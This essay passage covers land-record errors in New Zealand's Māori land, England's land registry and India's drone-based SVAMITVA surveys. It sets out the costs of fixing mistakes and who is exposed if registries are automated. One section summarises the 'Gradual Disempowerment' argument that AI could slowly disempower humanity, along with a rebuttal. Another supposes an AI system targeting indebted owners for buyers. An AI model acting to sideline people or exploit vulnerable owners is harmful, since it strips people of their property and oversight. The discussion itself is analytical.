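A binding record is useful because buyers and lenders can rely on it, but it also makes old mistakes expensive, as three recent New Zealand cases show.

In 1996 the Māori Land Court changed the Te Karaka 1B2B1 block from general land to Māori freehold land, but nobody registered the change on the title until 2022. In the meantime, according to the Māori Appellate Court's *Te Karaka* (2025), the Māori Land Court's records listed the block as Māori freehold land, while those of Land Information New Zealand, the government's land agency, listed it as general land. A buyer who checked only one set of records could have been misled.

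*Maori Land* recounts a similar case involving two Wellington developers at Ōtaki. In 2021 their company bought land that the register had listed as general land for about four decades. It was Māori freehold land, which has far less commercial value. The developers asked the Māori Land Court to let the mistake stand, and lost.

The third case went against descendants of a Māori owner. *Life Interest* (2026) describes how they lost their place on the record for land in Southland, and for rights to harvest muttonbirds, because of errors made in 1965. Their claim came through an informally adopted son, who had no right to inherit the land. His father's will had given him only the use of a family holiday home for life.

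The court may have been right to correct the record in each case. But people had relied on the earlier entries for decades, and putting the records online did not make them accurate. In *Māori Land Court Online Service*, Te Puni Kōkiri, the government's Māori development ministry, calls the Pātaka Whenua portal the "definitive source" of information about Māori land. Treating it as definitive is convenient for users, but it increases the damage from any mistake the portal repeats.

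An AI model could add mistakes of its own and might repeat them, misreading the same abbreviation in every deed it processed, whereas clerks tend to make different errors. The Indian contest set a target of 95 per cent accuracy for spotting features in photographs. A model that met it could still get 35 houses wrong in a village of 700. The target did not cover naming owners, but a wrongly drawn wall can give a neighbour part of someone's yard.

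People would lose property through such errors only if staff failed to catch them and the law then made them hard to undo. In England and Wales, anyone can object to an application, and a tribunal can decide disputes the parties cannot settle. HM Land Registry also budgets £6 million a year to compensate people for losses from mistakes in the register. One of its published performance measures tracks the share of applications that software completes, but its published accuracy measure covers only applications that people complete. The registry has other internal checks, but it should publish error rates for both kinds of application.

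Madhya Pradesh has not settled who is responsible for errors in its drone surveys. When its *patwaris*, the village land officials who handle registration, asked the government about this, the chief minister said they would not get into trouble for carrying out a government decision. His answer leaves unclear who will correct a family's boundary if it is wrong.

### Who pays to fix a mistake

Māori claimants had to pay for surveys, and many sold land to do so. In India, the government arranges the mapping by drone, which removes most of that danger. Madhya Pradesh has also said it will pay the stamp duty and registration costs.

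Correcting mistakes can still be expensive. In 2021, village officials in one Haryana district had to travel 300 kilometres to the Survey of India's office for each correction to a map. Once officials had finalised a map, owners with a dispute had to go to the revenue authorities or a civil court. If contesting an entry costs £600 and gives the owner an even chance of saving a plot worth £1,000, that chance is worth only £500. She is better off giving up the plot, even if it is hers.

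Digital systems can also cause delays for users. By April 2025 New Zealand's justice ministry had spent more than $24 million on the Māori Land Court's new system, three times the original allocation. RNZ's *Litany of issues with Maori Land Court digitisation* (2025) reports that the system was due in October 2020 and was still incomplete. Users complained, staff had more work, and owners had to wait. In *Processing delays*, the court apologised for slow processing, which it also attributed to staff turnover, the pandemic and a rise in applications.

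If AI handled every ordinary case, people with unusual cases would bear most of the cost of human attention. HM Land Registry plans to introduce a fast-track service and a managed service for applications that need extra support. This could help with complicated cases, but if a registry charged more for a caseworker than poorer owners could afford, they would have to accept whatever the software decided.

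### Buying from hundreds of owners

After 1873 a buyer's agent had to find each Māori owner and persuade them to sign, which became harder as ownership fragmented. If it cost £40 to trace and approach one owner, a block with 640 owners would cost £25,600 before the buyer had paid for any land. An AI system that did the same work for 50 pence an owner would reduce the cost to £320. It could also look for owners in debt and approach them first.

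Anyone can now search Māori land ownership online, which makes owners easier to find. But the 1993 Māori Land Act stops outsiders from buying individual shares, so the ownership records are of limited use to speculators. They are more useful to relatives who want to find one another and agree on a plan. The danger from speculators is greater where the law lets owners sell shares to anyone and a buyer force a division or sale of the whole property.

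SVAMITVA cards usually cover homes rather than shares in a large block, although Rawat Singh's case shows that homes and plots can also have several owners. Banks now accept the cards as security for loans, but such loans are still rare. The ministry counts 16,614 of them in seven states and territories, averaging about 1.07 million rupees. The scheme has produced 34.7 million cards, or roughly 2,100 for every loan. If borrowing against village homes became common, a bad harvest could put many homes on the market at once, much as debts to storekeepers put chiefs' shares on the market in Hawke's Bay.

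### When institutions no longer need people

These failures would do less harm if officials had strong reasons to fix them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that such reasons could weaken. Governments and markets serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI systems took over those roles, institutions could slowly stop serving people, even without an AI revolt or a sudden jump in capability. The paper argues that this could permanently disempower humanity, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it.

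HM Land Registry expects its income, £486 million in 2026/27, to cover its day-to-day spending, which gives it a reason to serve the buyers, lenders and lawyers who pay its fees. If companies run by AI systems came to pay most of those fees, managers might reasonably redesign the service around them, with instant filing and very short deadlines. An elderly owner with a box of old deeds would then become an expensive exception, even if nobody wanted her land.

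*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response posted online, agrees that states might care less about citizens whose work had lost its value, and that power could pass to a small group of officials, executives and owners of capital. But it finds little argument that all humans would lose power. If AI systems reliably obeyed the people in charge, it is hard to see how those people would lose control too.

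This is a strong objection to the claim about humanity as a whole, but it is less reassuring for ordinary owners, since a registry could work very well for a few rich people and badly for everyone else. New Zealand's settlers were likewise one group of people whose institutions served them well.

Present incentives mostly favour including people. Indian families who receive cards are expected to pay house tax, which gives village councils a reason to keep them on the record. Cards raised councils' property tax revenue in Maharashtra by 4.7 per cent, according to an evaluation by the business school IIM Ahmedabad, reported by ETV Bharat.

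### Why most owners are in a better position

The Native Land Court did most of its damage by converting one kind of ownership into another. In rich countries, that conversion is largely complete. Most property already belongs to named people who can sell it, and the register lists their names. An AI system that took over the register would start from those names. A homeowner who ignored a notice would normally still own the house, because the challenger would have to prove a better right. The changes that HM Land Registry has automated do not require anyone to decide from scratch who owns a piece of land.

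AI advisers could also help people who have no lawyer, like Moriori in 1870, or who would otherwise never hear about a case. An adviser could check the register every day, explain a notice in the owner's language and draft an objection within minutes. It could also help hundreds of co-owners find one another and organise a vote. Richer parties would probably have better advisers, but getting competent advice for the first time usually helps a person more than improving advice that is already good. The adviser would still need evidence, and somebody with the power to change the record would have to consider its objection.

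Registration itself can protect people who have no papers. Before SVAMITVA, a village family might have had only its neighbours' word that it owned its house. A card gives the family something to show a bank, a court or a relative who wants the house. ETV Bharat reports that total borrowing rose by 6.5 per cent across more than 8,000 bank branches in Madhya Pradesh, Gujarat and Maharashtra. These figures come through the ministry that runs the scheme, and higher borrowing is not always good for the borrower. The ministry told Parliament in December 2025 that it knew of no increase in bank credit or in the resolution of land disputes in Himachal Pradesh. But by then the state had issued only 5,419 cards, although the scheme had digitised 3.85 million parcels there, so it was too early to expect much.

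These are good reasons to think that a typical homeowner in a rich country has little to fear from an automated registry, as long as people can correct its mistakes. For a family without papers for its land, a careful registration scheme is probably safer than no record at all.

### Whose property is still exposed

People who hold land by custom are closer to the position of Māori in 1865. New Zealand has very little customary land left, but custom still governs much of the land in the Pacific islands and sub-Saharan Africa. Drone photographs can show a plot's house and wall but not a cousin's right to graze animals there after the harvest, and an AI system trained to assign each plot to one owner might leave that right out.

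Families who occupy land informally are also at risk, because their claim depends on officials believing that they live there. People who share a home with the person named on the card, such as a widow or an absent brother, are at risk too, as are heirs who have never recorded an inheritance. The Ministry of Panchayati Raj does not keep records by social group, so it is hard to know whether SVAMITVA serves India's poorer or lower-caste households as well as it serves others.

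Neighbours often have the best evidence for these claims, so it is important to ask them. In Maharashtra and Odisha, residents helped mark the boundaries, according to a 2020 report by the Property Rights Research Consortium that Rupavath cites. The consortium recommended involving communities from the mapping stage and creating a detailed procedure for complaints. The ministry had asked for the consortium's advice but left both recommendations out of the scheme's next framework.
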